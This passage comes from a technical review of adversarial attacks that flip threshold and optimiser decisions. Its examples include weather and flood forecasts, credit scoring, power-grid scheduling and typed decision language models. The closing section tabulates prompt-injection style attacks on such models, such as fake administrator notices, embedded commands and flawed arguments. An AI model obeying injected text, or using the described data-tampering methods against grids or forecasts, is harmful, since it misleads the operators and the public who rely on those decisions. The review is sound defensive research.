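The Carlini–Wagner version moved the output by almost exactly 0.2 with about a third of the input change, but took much more computation. A real attacker needs to shift the output by its margin from the threshold, which varies from moment to moment, so a fixed shift of 0.2 is not quite a threshold attack.

Random noise failed because its effects cancel out. Suppose the flood model has 72 inputs with equal gradient entries. Changing each by 0.075 standard deviations in the worst direction moves the forecast by 0.06 metres. If the directions are random, the typical movement is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{72}$, or about 0.007 metres. With a million inputs the factor is 1,000. A test with independent random noise is therefore a poor measure of how far an attacker could move the forecast. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same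 point about the weather model FourCastNet. Random noise in the inputs barely changes its average forecast, but the paper's attack could steer the forecast to a chosen temperature pattern. The rainfall noise in *Hapi* did more harm, probably because it was large and similar in neighbouring cells, so its effects added up.

An attacker who wants the output to look normal can also penalise unnecessary movement. Adding the term

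$$\lambda\,\max\{t-2\kappa-f(x'),\ 0\}$$

to the loss discourages the forecast from falling more than $2\kappa$ below the threshold. With $\kappa$ at 0.01 metres, the attack aims for a forecast between 3.98 and 3.99. Arif and colleagues use penalties of the same form against weather maps with extreme values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring places. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) shows what happens without such limits. Its attacker wants to move a network's output by at least a set amount, but the loss keeps falling as the output moves further, so it also rewards movement that the attacker does not need.

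### Missed defaults in a credit model

Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, reports how an attack changes lending decisions at fixed thresholds. Baviskar divided loans made through the US company Lending Club in 2014 and 2015 into a calm period and a stressed one, using the VIX, an index of expected stock-market volatility (below 15 for calm, above 20 for stressed), and trained a separate model on each. Each model predicts the probability that a borrower will default and flags the loan if that probability reaches a threshold. The attacker could change every feature of a loan by up to 0.1, in ten steps. Each test used 2,000 loans.

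| Threshold | Period | Missed defaults before | Missed defaults after | Good loans flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Calm | 0.9% | 2.3% | 49.9% |
| Balanced | Stress | 1.6% | 5.8% | 44.3% |
| Conservative | Calm | 2.9% | 7.2% | 39.7% |
| Conservative | Stress | 5.5% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| High-risk | Calm | 4.3% | 8.6% | 21.0% |
| High-risk | Stress | 7.4% | 12.1% | 19.7% |

At the balanced threshold, missed defaults rose by 1.4 percentage points in the calm period and 4.1 under stress. Baviskar concludes that models are more fragile in bad times. The results at the other thresholds support this much less. At the high-risk threshold, the rise was 4.3 points in the calm period and 4.7 under stress, and at the conservative threshold it was slightly larger in the calm period, at 4.3 points against 4.1. The balanced result is also based on few cases. About 350 of the 2,000 loans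 in each test ended in default, so the attack made the model miss roughly 5 more defaults in the calm period and 15 more under stress.

Most of the flips were false triggers. In the calm period, the attack made the balanced rule flag more than 800 good loans. An attack that raises the model's error on every loan would be expected to do this, since it pushes good borrowers' scores up and bad borrowers' scores down. A borrower who expects to default wants only the second effect, but nearly 98% of the defaulters in the calm test were still flagged. The average predicted loss per loan also roughly tripled in the calm period, from $157 to $491, so anyone watching the average would have noticed.

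Before the attack, the models ranked defaulters above other borrowers perfectly, to four decimal places. No lender can predict defaults that accurately. Baviskar attributes the result to features that separate the two groups well, but some of those features may have recorded what happened after the loan was made. The thresholds are also unclear. Baviskar says the conservative one flags the riskiest 10% of loans, but more than 17% of the loans defaulted, so such a rule would miss over 40% of defaults even without an attack. The reported miss rate of 2.9% fits a cut-off at a predicted probability of 0.9 much better.

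The models are also made of decision trees, whose output stays constant until a feature crosses a split point and then jumps. Baviskar estimated the gradient by changing each feature by 0.0001. A change that small usually crosses no split point, so the estimated gradient is usually zero, and the attack may have missed many changes that would have worked. Testers of tree models should search across the split points instead of following a gradient.

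Baviskar suggests that the same input change flips more decisions in bad times because more risk scores are close to the thresholds. That is plausible, and a lender could check it by comparing the margins in the two periods. Baviskar did not test it, and each period had its own model, so the difference could also come from the models. The study is weak evidence about how much economic stress matters, but it is a good reason to test a threshold on data from periods when many cases are close to it, instead of on a yearly average.

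### False and hidden extreme weather

The attack on Google's weather model GenCast gives stronger evidence that tiny input changes can push a forecast over a threshold. Imgrund and colleagues describe it as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements. This percentage is the size of the added noise relative to the standard deviation of the background error (the usual gap between a short-range forecast and the merged observations), not the share of readings altered. The attack can spread this noise over all of the model's inputs, which number more than five million for each point in time, so tiny gradient entries can add up to a large change in the forecast.

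Imgrund and colleagues randomly picked 100 large towns and cities and a time in 2022 for each. They tried to push the forecast wind, temperature or rainfall there past an extreme value by altering the inputs from two days earlier. They set the extreme values from the top 1% of yearly maximum departures from normal weather, averaged over the globe. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rain. Even a statistical test given an exact description of the natural noise would have caught only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain.

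The attack follows a gradient like the ones above, but calculating it exactly would take too much computation because GenCast refines random noise into a forecast over 40 steps. Imgrund and colleagues approximated the process with two steps at randomly chosen noise levels, and updated the input 50 times so that the result would not depend on a single random draw. With the cruder approximation that developers use in training, the attack moved the rain forecast only a third as far. Two earlier attacks on similar models never reached the extreme values for wind or rain, even with noise of 0.25%, so a tester who had tried only those could have wrongly concluded that the model was safe.

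The attack flips the decision by changing the local forecast a great deal. With noise of 0.25%, it added 30.7 metres per second of wind, 24.6 °C, or 221 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Even the weakest successful attacks had to turn ordinary weather into an extreme. The study therefore shows that an attacker can cause a false trigger with small input changes, but the change in the forecast would be obvious to anyone who looked at it. A forecast already close to an alert level should need less noise, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this. They also compared the forecasts with their own extreme values and did not run a real warning system.

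Imgrund and colleagues demonstrated suppression on three historical events by adding noise of up to 0.25% two and a half days before the peak. They moved the predicted track of Hurricane Katrina. For Cyclone Amphan, which hit India and Bangladesh in 2020, the forecast rain vanished from the target region, and the steps in between looked plausible, with the storm raining itself out over the sea. The attack on the European heat wave of 2006 removed the heat but overshot, so the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in midsummer. They note that the attacker could reduce this effect by aiming for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one.

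An attacker would also have to keep altering the data until officials had made the decision. Weather services issue new forecasts all the time, and a false heat wave that disappears from the next one may not lead anybody to act.

It is also unclear whether the attack exploits a flaw in GenCast or the weather's real sensitivity to small disturbances. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), which also uses GenCast, draws this distinction and looks for changes that could occur in the real atmosphere. If the attack depends on a flaw, a traditional physics-based model given the same altered data should not predict the false event, so comparing the two forecasts would expose the false prediction. If the atmosphere really is that sensitive, the traditional model could make the same error. Imgrund and colleagues attacked only GenCast, so their results do not show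 which explanation is correct.

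## Flipping a decision computed by an optimiser or another program

An attacker flips a threshold decision by moving one number past one limit. In a predict-then-optimise system, the solver selects the plan with the best objective value among those the constraints allow, so the attacker has to make a different plan appear best.

### A job that can run in either of two hours

Suppose a factory has a job that uses 10 MWh of electricity and can run in hour A or hour B. The model forecasts a price of 50.0 euros per MWh for A and 50.4 for B, so the solver picks A. An attacker raises the forecast for A by 0.3 and lowers the one for B by 0.2. The forecasts are now 50.3 and 50.2, and the job moves to B. Adding 10 euros to both original forecasts would cause a much larger error but leave the job in A, because both options would look 100 euros more expensive.

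The regret, or extra cost over the best plan, depends on the true prices. If these are 48 euros in A and 60 in B, the job costs 600 euros in B instead of 480 in A, so the regret is 120 euros. If the prices are reversed, the same attack saves the factory 120 euros. Each case counts as one flip, and an attacker who doesn't know the true prices can't be sure which will happen.

### A limit on the harm

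A short calculation limits how much such a flip can cost. Let $c$ be the true prices, $c'$ the attacked forecast, $x'$ the plan that the solver picks from $c'$, and $x^*$ the best plan at the true prices. Here $x$ stands for a plan, meaning the amount of electricity used in each hour, and $c\cdot x$ is its total cost. The regret is then

$$\text{regret} = c\cdot x' - c\cdot x^* = c\cdot(x'-x^*).$$

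The solver picked $x'$ because it looked no more expensive than $x^*$ under the attacked forecast, so $c'\cdot(x'-x^*)$ is zero or negative. Subtracting it cannot make the right-hand side smaller, so

$$\text{regret} \le c\cdot(x'-x^*) - c'\cdot(x'-x^*) = (c-c')\cdot(x'-x^*).$$

In the two-hour example, the attacked forecast was 2.3 euros too high for A and 9.8 too low for B, and the plan moved 10 MWh from A to B. The limit is therefore 23 + 98 = 121 euros, one euro more than the actual regret. The attacker's changes account for only 5 of the 121 euros, and the other 116 come from errors the forecast already had, mainly for hour B. The attack was this expensive because it pushed the factory into an hour whose price the model had badly underestimated.

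If every attacked price is within half a euro of the true price, moving the job can cost at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 euros. A small forecast error therefore causes only a small regret, even when the decision flips. This limit holds whenever the solver finds the cheapest plan, so it also applies to schedules with on–off choices. If the solver may return a plan up to $g$ euros more expensive than the cheapest, the limit rises by $g$.

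The average harm can be much smaller than the harm on one day. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) proves that, for linear costs, the average avoidable regret depends only on the expected costs given the model's inputs. If those expected costs are 50.0 and 50.4, moving the job to B costs 4 euros on average, although it may cost or save far more on a particular day.

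Small attacks also flip only the schedules that are close to a tie, where a wrong choice costs the least. If near-ties are not unusually common, halving the size of the attack roughly halves both the number of flips and the cost of each one, which cuts the average harm to about a quarter. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, use the limited number of near-ties to explain why ordinary forecasting can lead to very good decisions as a model learns from more data. However, they study unintentional forecasting errors. An attacker with better price predictions than the factory's can choose the days when the factory's forecast is most wrong, as in the 120-euro example.

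### When a small error can cost a lot

The limit applies when the model forecasts only prices and the total cost is proportional to them. It can fail badly in other cases.

One such case is a forecast that determines which plans are allowed. Suppose a grid operator has several 60 MW generators and must decide today how many to run tomorrow. The model correctly forecasts a demand of 121 MW, which needs three generators. An attacker lowers the forecast to 119 MW, so the operator starts only two, and the grid is 1 MW short. Running two generators is not an allowed plan at the true demand, and its low cost leaves out the blackout. For a related reason, Mandi and colleagues restrict their survey to forecasts that affect only the objective. If a model also predicts the constraints, the chosen plan may turn out to be impossible.

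In the same example, an unneeded generator uses some extra fuel, whereas a missing one can leave customers without power. Robust optimisers plan for a range of demand instead of a single figure, which reduces this risk but raises operating costs.

Fixed payouts are another exception. If an insurance contract pays a million euros when the temperature passes 40 °C, an error of 0.1 degrees can cost the full million. The limit also leaves out the later consequences of irreversible actions. For example, a factory that shuts down a furnace because tomorrow's electricity looks expensive may need days to restart it, and tomorrow's prices don't include the cost of that delay.

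### Attacking the plan

Like the siren's rule, the solver has no useful gradient. If the forecast for hour A rises from 50.0 to 50.1, the job stays in A and the regret doesn't change.

The same thing happens in larger problems. A linear program, which has a linear cost and linear constraints, always has a best plan at a corner of the set of allowed plans. There are finitely many corners, so the plan usually stays the same when prices change slightly. Writing $z$ for the model's inputs, the chain rule gives

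$$\frac{d\,\text{regret}}{dz} = \frac{d\,\text{regret}}{dx'}\cdot\frac{dx'}{dc'}\cdot\frac{dc'}{dz}.$$

The middle factor is zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero too.

Mandi and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. Researchers developed them for decision-focused learning, which trains a model to reduce regret instead of prediction error and needs the same gradient. One way is to replace the solver with a smooth version. In the two-hour example, the smooth version could split the job and put this share of it in hour A:

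$$s = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big((p_A-p_B)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the forecast prices, and $\tau$ controls how gradually the job moves between the hours. With $\tau$ at 0.5 euros, the original forecasts put 6.9 of the 10 MWh in A. Raising $p_A$ by 0.1 reduces this to about 6.5 MWh, so the attacker now has a gradient to follow. With the attacked forecasts of 50.3 and 50.2, the smooth version puts 4.5 MWh in A. The actual job can't be split, so the attacker reruns the real solver to check that the job has moved.

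If $\tau$ is too small, the gradient is again almost zero except near a tie, and if it is too large, the smooth plan no longer resembles the real one. Other methods average the plans from many randomly perturbed forecasts, or replace the regret with a related loss that has a useful gradient.

A tester can also avoid differentiating through the solver by choosing an alternative plan in advance. The alternative's forecast cost minus the current plan's forecast cost is a smooth function of the model's inputs, so the tester can push this difference below zero with the methods for thresholds. The current plan then no longer has the lowest forecast cost, so the solver must return a different plan, although it may be a third one whose cost is even lower.

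Suppose the price model in the two-hour example has two inputs, both measured in standard deviations:

- Raising expected demand by one unit raises both prices by 2 euros.
- Raising expected solar power by one unit lowers the price in A by 0.2 euros and the price in B by 1 euro.

The attacker can change each input by up to 0.6. An output-targeted attack that pushes prices up raises demand and lowers solar power. The forecasts become 51.32 and 52.20, and the job stays in A by a larger margin than before. A decision-targeted attack raises only solar power. The forecasts become 49.88 and 49.80, and the job moves to B, although neither forecast has changed by more than 0.6 euros.

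### An early comparison of the two attacks

Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compared both kinds of attack on ten decision-focused methods. An eleventh model, which Farhat trained only to predict accurately, served as a baseline. There were three problems:

- choosing the most valuable half-hours of a day under a weight limit, with values based on Irish electricity prices
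- choosing investments under a limit on risk
- finding the cheapest path across maps from the video game *Warcraft*.

Each attack took one fast-gradient-sign step that changed each input by at most 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15. For the decision-targeted version, Farhat used the smoothing from each method's training to get a gradient of the regret.

In the half-hour problem, the methods with the lowest regret before the attack generally held up best against the output-targeted attack and worst against the decision-targeted one. For example, Smart Predict-then-Optimize did well against the first attack and poorly against the second, at both weight limits that Farhat tried. In the other two problems, all the methods held up fairly well against both attacks. Their predictions were also more accurate there, and Farhat suggests that this accuracy protects a model. A model that makes good decisions from inaccurate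 predictions may be easier to attack.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three problems are too few to separate the effect of accuracy from other differences. Farhat also counted a method as robust if the attack changed its results little, so a model that chose badly both before and after the attack could count as robust. Each decision-targeted attack relied on the method's own smoothing, so a method may have looked robust only because its smoothing gave the attacker a poor gradient. The baseline model did not face the decision-targeted attack because it had no smoothing. An attacker could have borrowed another method's smoothing, or chosen an alternative plan and attacked the cost gap between that plan and the original one.

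Farhat presents most results as plots and reports regret rather than the share of decisions that flipped. The study is therefore mainly useful as an early warning that a model's apparent robustness can depend on the attack used to test it.

### False demand forecasts and power cuts

Two studies from 2019 show that the damage can be much worse when a forecast enters a constraint. Grid operators decide a day ahead which generators to run, and the planned output has to match the forecast demand. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* simulated this with Swiss demand data and seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW. Demand was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, and the operator kept a reserve of 3% of forecast demand.

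The attacker could change the temperature forecasts by up to 4 °F (about 2.2 °C) but did not know the demand model's parameters. They either trained a surrogate on the same historical data or estimated the gradient by querying the real model with slightly higher and lower values of each input. The attacks raised the average forecast error of three neural networks from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

When the attacker raised the forecasts, the simulated operator ran unneeded generators. On some days the added cost reached four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. Lowering the forecasts did more harm. Over ten weeks, an attacker using a surrogate forced the operator to cut power to some customers on 27% of days, and an attacker using queries did so on 31%. On one of these days, the false forecast led the operator to leave a 1,500 MW generator off, and midday demand then exceeded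 the forecast by more than 1,000 MW.

These power cuts are to be expected with a 3% reserve, because a forecast that is 10% too low is off by more than three times the reserve. A forecast that is 2% too low might cause no shortage.

The attacks above pushed total demand as far as possible in one direction. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, also used the schedule itself to choose where to attack. They simulated two standard test grids, with 14 and 118 connection points, where each location has its own demand forecast and the power lines have limits. If the attacker knows the grid's layout, the attack works as follows:

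1. Find the lines and generators that are closest to their limits, and pick a vulnerable location near them.
2. Alter the temperature data to produce the highest and the lowest demand forecast for that location.
3. Solve the generator schedule with each forecast, and keep the one more likely to change which generators run.
4. Add another location if the schedule still hasn't changed, up to a set number.

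This attack needs a gradient for the demand model, which the attacker estimates from queries. The attacker reruns the solver for each candidate, so the attack doesn't need a gradient through the solver.

On the smaller grid, the strongest version caused power cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days with temperature changes of up to 5 °F. Altering the forecast for one location was enough on more than 40 days. An attacker who did not know the grid's layout and chose locations at random also caused power cuts. No power cuts occurred with the original forecasts. The grid's total capacity was more than 1.5 times the yearly peak in demand, but the cuts happened because the false forecasts led the operator to leave too many generators off.

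Both studies probably overstate the danger to a real grid, because the simulated operator has to keep the generators chosen the day before. A real operator updates the forecast during the day and can often start other generators or buy power from neighbours. The results apply best to schedules that are hard to change once the true demand becomes clear.

### False price forecasts and factory schedules

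The evidence is much more reassuring when a forecast affects only the cost. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) studied demand response, in which factories save money by using more electricity when it is cheap.

Kortmann and Cramer's neural network predicts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices in Germany from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind power and solar power. A solver then schedules a factory's production to minimise the forecast cost. In the main experiment, a model factory normally uses 1 MW, can halve its consumption, and can store three hours' worth of its product. It must still make the same total amount each day. Kortmann and Cramer varied the factory's spare capacity from 5% to 50% and tested it on data from November 2024. Without an attack, flexible scheduling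 cost 3.2% to 8.3% less than running at a constant rate.

The attacker knows the price model and can change each input by up to $\varepsilon$ standard deviations, in ten gradient steps. The output-targeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from the original one. The other attack steers it towards a mirrored target:

$$\hat{y} = \mu - 3(y-\mu)$$

Here $y$ is the original price forecast for an hour and $\mu$ is the day's average. If the average is 50 euros, the target for an hour forecast at 40 is 80, and the target for an hour forecast at 60 is 20. A forecast near this target would make the factory produce the most in the hours that are actually expensive. The factor of three exaggerates the reversal to strengthen the attack.

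The output-targeted attack changed the price forecasts two to three times as much as the mirror attack but did less financial damage. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the model factory kept more than 70% of its savings under the output-targeted attack, while the mirror attack eliminated them. The output-targeted attack tended to move all 24 prices up or down together. Since the factory has to use the same total amount of electricity each day, an equal shift in every price changes the cost of every possible schedule by the same amount. The cheapest schedule therefore stays the same, as it did when 10 euros was added to both hours in the earlier example.

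Kortmann and Cramer judged from plots of the altered inputs that a person would fairly easily notice changes above 0.1 standard deviations. Within that limit, the model factory kept about 90% of its savings. The mirror attack also did limited damage in simulations of four real industrial processes that use electricity to make chemicals or metals. The table shows the results for November 2024 and also gives each loss as a share of the saving.

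| Process | Saving without an attack | Loss at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | Loss at $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

At the larger limit, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run at a constant rate. The hydrogen plant could also shut down completely for some hours, so its schedule included on–off choices. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the mirror attack changed just over 10% of the values that describe these choices, and the output-targeted attack changed about 7%. Counting these changes alone would greatly understate the difference in cost, because the plant lost 88% of its saving under the mirror attack and less than 40% under the output-targeted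 attack.

Under the mirror attack with $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, the most flexible model factory still saved money in summer, but its savings fell to about zero in winter. Kortmann and Cramer explain that summer prices depend heavily on solar power, and the attack could not easily reverse the daily pattern this creates. A test on summer data alone would understate the risk.

The 90% figure is not guaranteed, because it assumes a limit that Kortmann and Cramer chose by eye, and they did not run an automatic detector. Their test was harsher than reality in one respect, since a real attacker would rarely know the price model. But a stronger attack is possible, because they targeted the forecast and only guessed at what would harm the schedule. A mirrored forecast reverses the price order even of hours between which the factory can't move production. For example, a factory with three hours of storage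 may be unable to move production from evening to early morning, so reversing those two prices is wasted effort.

Kortmann and Cramer therefore call for attacks that explicitly use the optimiser's sensitivities, meaning how the schedule responds to each price. A tester could do this with a smoothed solver, or by picking an expensive schedule that the factory can follow and attacking the cost gap. Until somebody runs such a test, the 90% figure covers only these factories under two fairly simple attacks. The limit on regret still applies where the cost is linear, so a factory can use it to calculate how large the price errors would have to be to cause a serious loss.

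### Moving a cyclone's forecast track

Some programs that act on a forecast apply rules instead of optimising. TempestExtremes, which finds cyclones in GraphCast's weather forecasts, uses rules written by experts. It looks for places with low sea-level pressure and a warm storm core, and joins those that meet its conditions into a track. Each condition is either met or not, so the track has no useful gradient.

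*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* presents Cyc-Attack, which replaces TempestExtremes with a neural network while searching for a change to the forecast. The network takes a weather map and estimates the probability of a cyclone in each cell of a global grid. The attacker uses the network's gradient to alter the forecast, then runs TempestExtremes on the result to see which track it finds.

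The main difficulty is that cyclones are rare. The test maps contained 578 cyclone locations and almost 42 million locations without one, so a network that never predicted a cyclone would be right more than 99.99% of the time but useless to the attacker. To deal with this, the researchers used a training loss that gives little weight to cells the network already classifies confidently and correctly. They also spread each cyclone location over the neighbouring cells, with smaller values further away, so that the network had a small region to find instead of a single point.

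Spreading each cyclone location over a radius of two cells cut the network's false alarms from about 400 per map to about 12, but it also reduced the share of locations the network found from 99% to 81%. The researchers chose this version for the attack.

Errors in the substitute network can also stop an attack too early. If the network wrongly predicts a cyclone where the attacker wants one, the attack would barely change the forecast there, and TempestExtremes would still find no cyclone. Cyc-Attack marks such places and keeps changing the forecast there. It also makes smaller changes further from the target track and penalises them more heavily, which helps to avoid stray cyclones and zigzag paths.

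The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least half of the points on the target track were close to the track that TempestExtremes found. The table compares Cyc-Attack with the most successful of three earlier attacks and with two weakened versions of itself. A false track is one that shares no points with the target.

| Attack | Success, 285 cyclones over 3 days | False tracks | Success, 10 major cyclones over 9.5 days | False tracks |
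|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 55.7% | 5.4% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Best earlier attack | 32.0% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 59.3% |
| Cyc-Attack without spreading | 28.0% | 9.3% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Cyc-Attack without distance weights | 10.4% | 59.9% | 2.7% | 89.0% |

Handling rare events roughly doubled the success rate on the larger set, and limiting changes far from the target mattered even more. The results for major cyclones are less certain because there were only ten of them.

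These attacks made less than a hundredth of the overall change that the earlier attacks made, but they could move individual values on the map by up to ten standard deviations. Three standard anomaly detectors caught between 84% and 87% of the altered forecasts. Tightening this limit on individual values made the changes harder to detect but the attack much less effective.

Most of the experiments also assume that the attacker can edit the forecast after GraphCast has produced it. That could happen if one organisation makes the forecast and another downloads it to track storms. An attacker who can change only the weather observations must find inputs that make GraphCast produce the altered forecast, which is harder. The researchers tried this on Hurricane Delta with projected gradient descent. The original track disappeared, but the new one only partly matched the target.

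This result is a failure for an attacker who wants to send emergency crews to a particular coast, but removing the track could be enough to prevent a warning on the original coast, provided that officials rely on this forecast alone. The study does not model the decision to issue a warning, so it does not show how often either attack would change what officials do.

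## Flipping decisions made by language models

An attacker may be able to change a language model's decision about a customer's complaint just by writing the complaint, whereas changing a river forecast requires tampering with a gauge or a data feed. The most direct evidence on such attacks concerns typed decision models, which return a probability for each option the caller sets. This evidence comes from preprints of September and October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check or repeat the experiments.

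### From a request to an action

A program that calls a typed decision model sends it a state and one or more questions. The state is the content to judge, for example a customer's message together with the record of the order. TypeSafe's model Jev takes three types of question:

- A Noul question asks whether a statement is true. Jev returns the probability of yes.
- A Choice question lists options. Jev returns a probability for each of them.
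- A Score question asks for a level on a scale. Jev returns a probability for each level, and the answer is the weighted average. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for levels 0, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.1.

Choice and Score answers also come with a confidence between 0 and 1.

The caller's program then decides what to do. Suppose a shop asks whether a customer is entitled to a refund, and its program pays if the probability of yes is at least 0.70, the action threshold. Below that, the program might refuse the refund or send the case to a person. A program can also use two thresholds. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a banking example from TypeSafe's documentation in which the program approves a transfer above a confidence of 0.9 and sends the case to a person below 0.5.

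The attacker usually writes part of the state, such as a support ticket or a note on an insurance claim. In some systems the attacker also writes the descriptions of the options, for instance when sellers describe the products the model picks from. The attacker can send trial requests to the public service and read the probabilities it returns.

### What is public about Jev

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. Tang and Zheng reviewed the 28 papers on Jev and similar models that researchers had posted by 24 September. TypeSafe says that Jev is not a large language model, but Hu and colleagues class all typed decision models as language models. TypeSafe has published how to call Jev and its price, $0.042 per million input tokens. It has named its training method, reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, but has not published the architecture, the training data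 or the training reward. (A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the statements it rates at 0.70 are true.) Outsiders cannot compute Jev's gradient, so attacks on it rely on queries.

Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so a single answer hides any smaller effect. Its answers can also differ between identical requests. One study in Tang and Zheng's review found that 4 of 510 labels changed on a repeat, and another found changes in at most 1.33% of 300 decisions. A tester therefore also has to repeat the unmodified requests and compare the changes under attack with those that occur without one.

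Tang and Zheng count at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface. They include JevLite, SemIf-4B and this-that-model-1.0 for text, Visual Jev and PixelJev for images, and two smaller models, Laya and Open-Jev. Six of the eight systems that they describe in detail use an ordinary language model but read only its scores for the allowed answers. If $z_k$ is the score for option $k$, the model returns

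$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

where the sum covers only the caller's options. By October 2026 OpenAI also offered a decision service, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, included among the 30 model configurations that they tested on text.

### Meaning as the budget

A limit on the size of a change works badly for text. Deleting the word "not" removes three letters and can reverse the right answer, whereas a complete rewrite may leave the right answer alone. Researchers therefore limit the change in meaning. After the edit, a careful reader must still give the original answer. Hu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

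$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x_\delta),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Pres}(x, x_\delta) = 1,\quad Q \le B.$$

Here $x$ is the original request, $x_\delta$ is the altered one, $y$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from $y$. For a Choice question, $\ell$ is the probability of the strongest wrong option minus the probability of the right one, so the decision flips when $\ell$ becomes positive. $\text{Pres}$ is 1 if the edit preserves the right answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker may send at most $B$ queries. This limit allows long additions, and many of the attack texts in *JevAdvBench* run from 30 to 180 words.

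A computer can check exactly whether each input moved by less than 0.1, but someone has to judge whether an answer has changed, and the flip rates depend heavily on who judges.

Hu and colleagues used language models for almost all of this judging. One model judged each edit three times, and the majority verdict counted. Every edit that had fooled any of the tested models then went through a stricter review, in which a model from a second company had to confirm each removal. After these reviews and a few mechanical rules, 5,586 of the 7,802 edits remained.

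To test the review, Hu and colleagues compared it with another language model's verdicts on 52 edits. The first stage agreed with that model on 75% of them, but two reviewers who both usually answer "unchanged" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.14 for the first stage and 0.41 for the stricter review. The 0.41 may overstate the agreement, because they had also used the 52 verdicts to adjust the stricter review's instructions.

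Lan and colleagues gave the altered question to two other language models without showing them the right answer, and accepted the edit only if both answered correctly. This check can reject valid attacks, because an edit that fools Jev may also fool one of the checkers. People made the final decision on the text edits in a smaller, curated set, but the flip rates for the full pool of edits rely on the automatic check.

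The right action is easier to judge in *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026). The attacker asks for something the user never requested, so the model should still finish the user's task. Wu and Lim inspected 100 of their test cases by hand to confirm this.

Edits that add a claim are the hardest to judge, because the claim is also evidence. Suppose a customer adds that an employee has already agreed to the refund. If the model sees only the message, it is debatable whether believing the customer is a mistake. To address one form of this problem, the stricter review in *JevAdvBench* removed 221 edits because the attacker had inserted text into the passage that the question was about. Careful people could still disagree about some of the remaining flips.

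### Small edits and arguments

*JevAdvBench* contains 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support requests and moderating posts. For most of its twelve attacks, a language model proposes 24 edits at a time, receives Jev's answer to each, and uses them to propose more. The search ends when Jev's answer is on the wrong side of the decision boundary by at least 0.1, or when the queries run out. Hu and colleagues attacked only decisions that Jev had made correctly.

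The attacks flipped 46.3% of these decisions, while repeating the same requests unedited flipped 0.17%. The table gives the flip rate for each attack before and after the review of meaning.

| What the attacker does | Query limit | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders the options | 128 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Paraphrases a passage | 64 | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Adds wrong options that resemble the right one | 64 | 38.4% | 8.3% |
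| Swaps in synonyms | 256 | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Puts a command in a wrong option's description | 96 | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| Changes letters | 1,024 | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Adds somebody's opinion about the answer | 96 | 63.5% | 57.5% |
| Adds background text | 96 | 75.9% | 67.4% |
| Reorders the evidence | 128 | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| Adds a flawed argument | 96 | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Adds a notice from a false administrator | 96 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
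| Adds a command to give a certain answer | 96 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Small edits mostly failed, although the attacker could try more than twice as many synonyms as arguments. The review ruled out most of the apparent successes with synonyms, which suggests that many of those edits had changed the right answer. Flawed arguments did almost as well as direct commands. Hidden commands don't explain this, because a keyword search found commands in only 17 of 536 such arguments, and the rest flipped 77.6% of decisions.

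Reordering the evidence, which changes no words, appears to be an exception, but the result is uncertain. The method applies to only 50 questions, which require the model to combine several facts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 100%.

In the first version of *JevAdvBench*, which used fixed texts and no search, unrelated sentences flipped only 4.6% of decisions, and an unrelated note in the state flipped only 2.2%. In the second version, the language model wrote the background text to produce a particular wrong answer. The review rejected 57% of these texts, but those that remained may still hint at the wrong answer without arguing for it, which could explain the result for background text.

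On a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack, the first proposal flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. In the first version, a fixed opinion flipped 12.1%, and minor changes to words and spacing flipped 1.0%, the same as repeating the request. A tester who tries only ready-made texts would greatly underestimate how many decisions a patient attacker can flip.

In the first version, a fixed command to give a certain answer changed 35 Noul answers from yes to no, but only 2 from no to yes. If a yes triggers the action, such a command would suppress the action much more often than it would trigger it falsely. A fixed opinion worked about equally well in both directions, with 8 and 11 flips.

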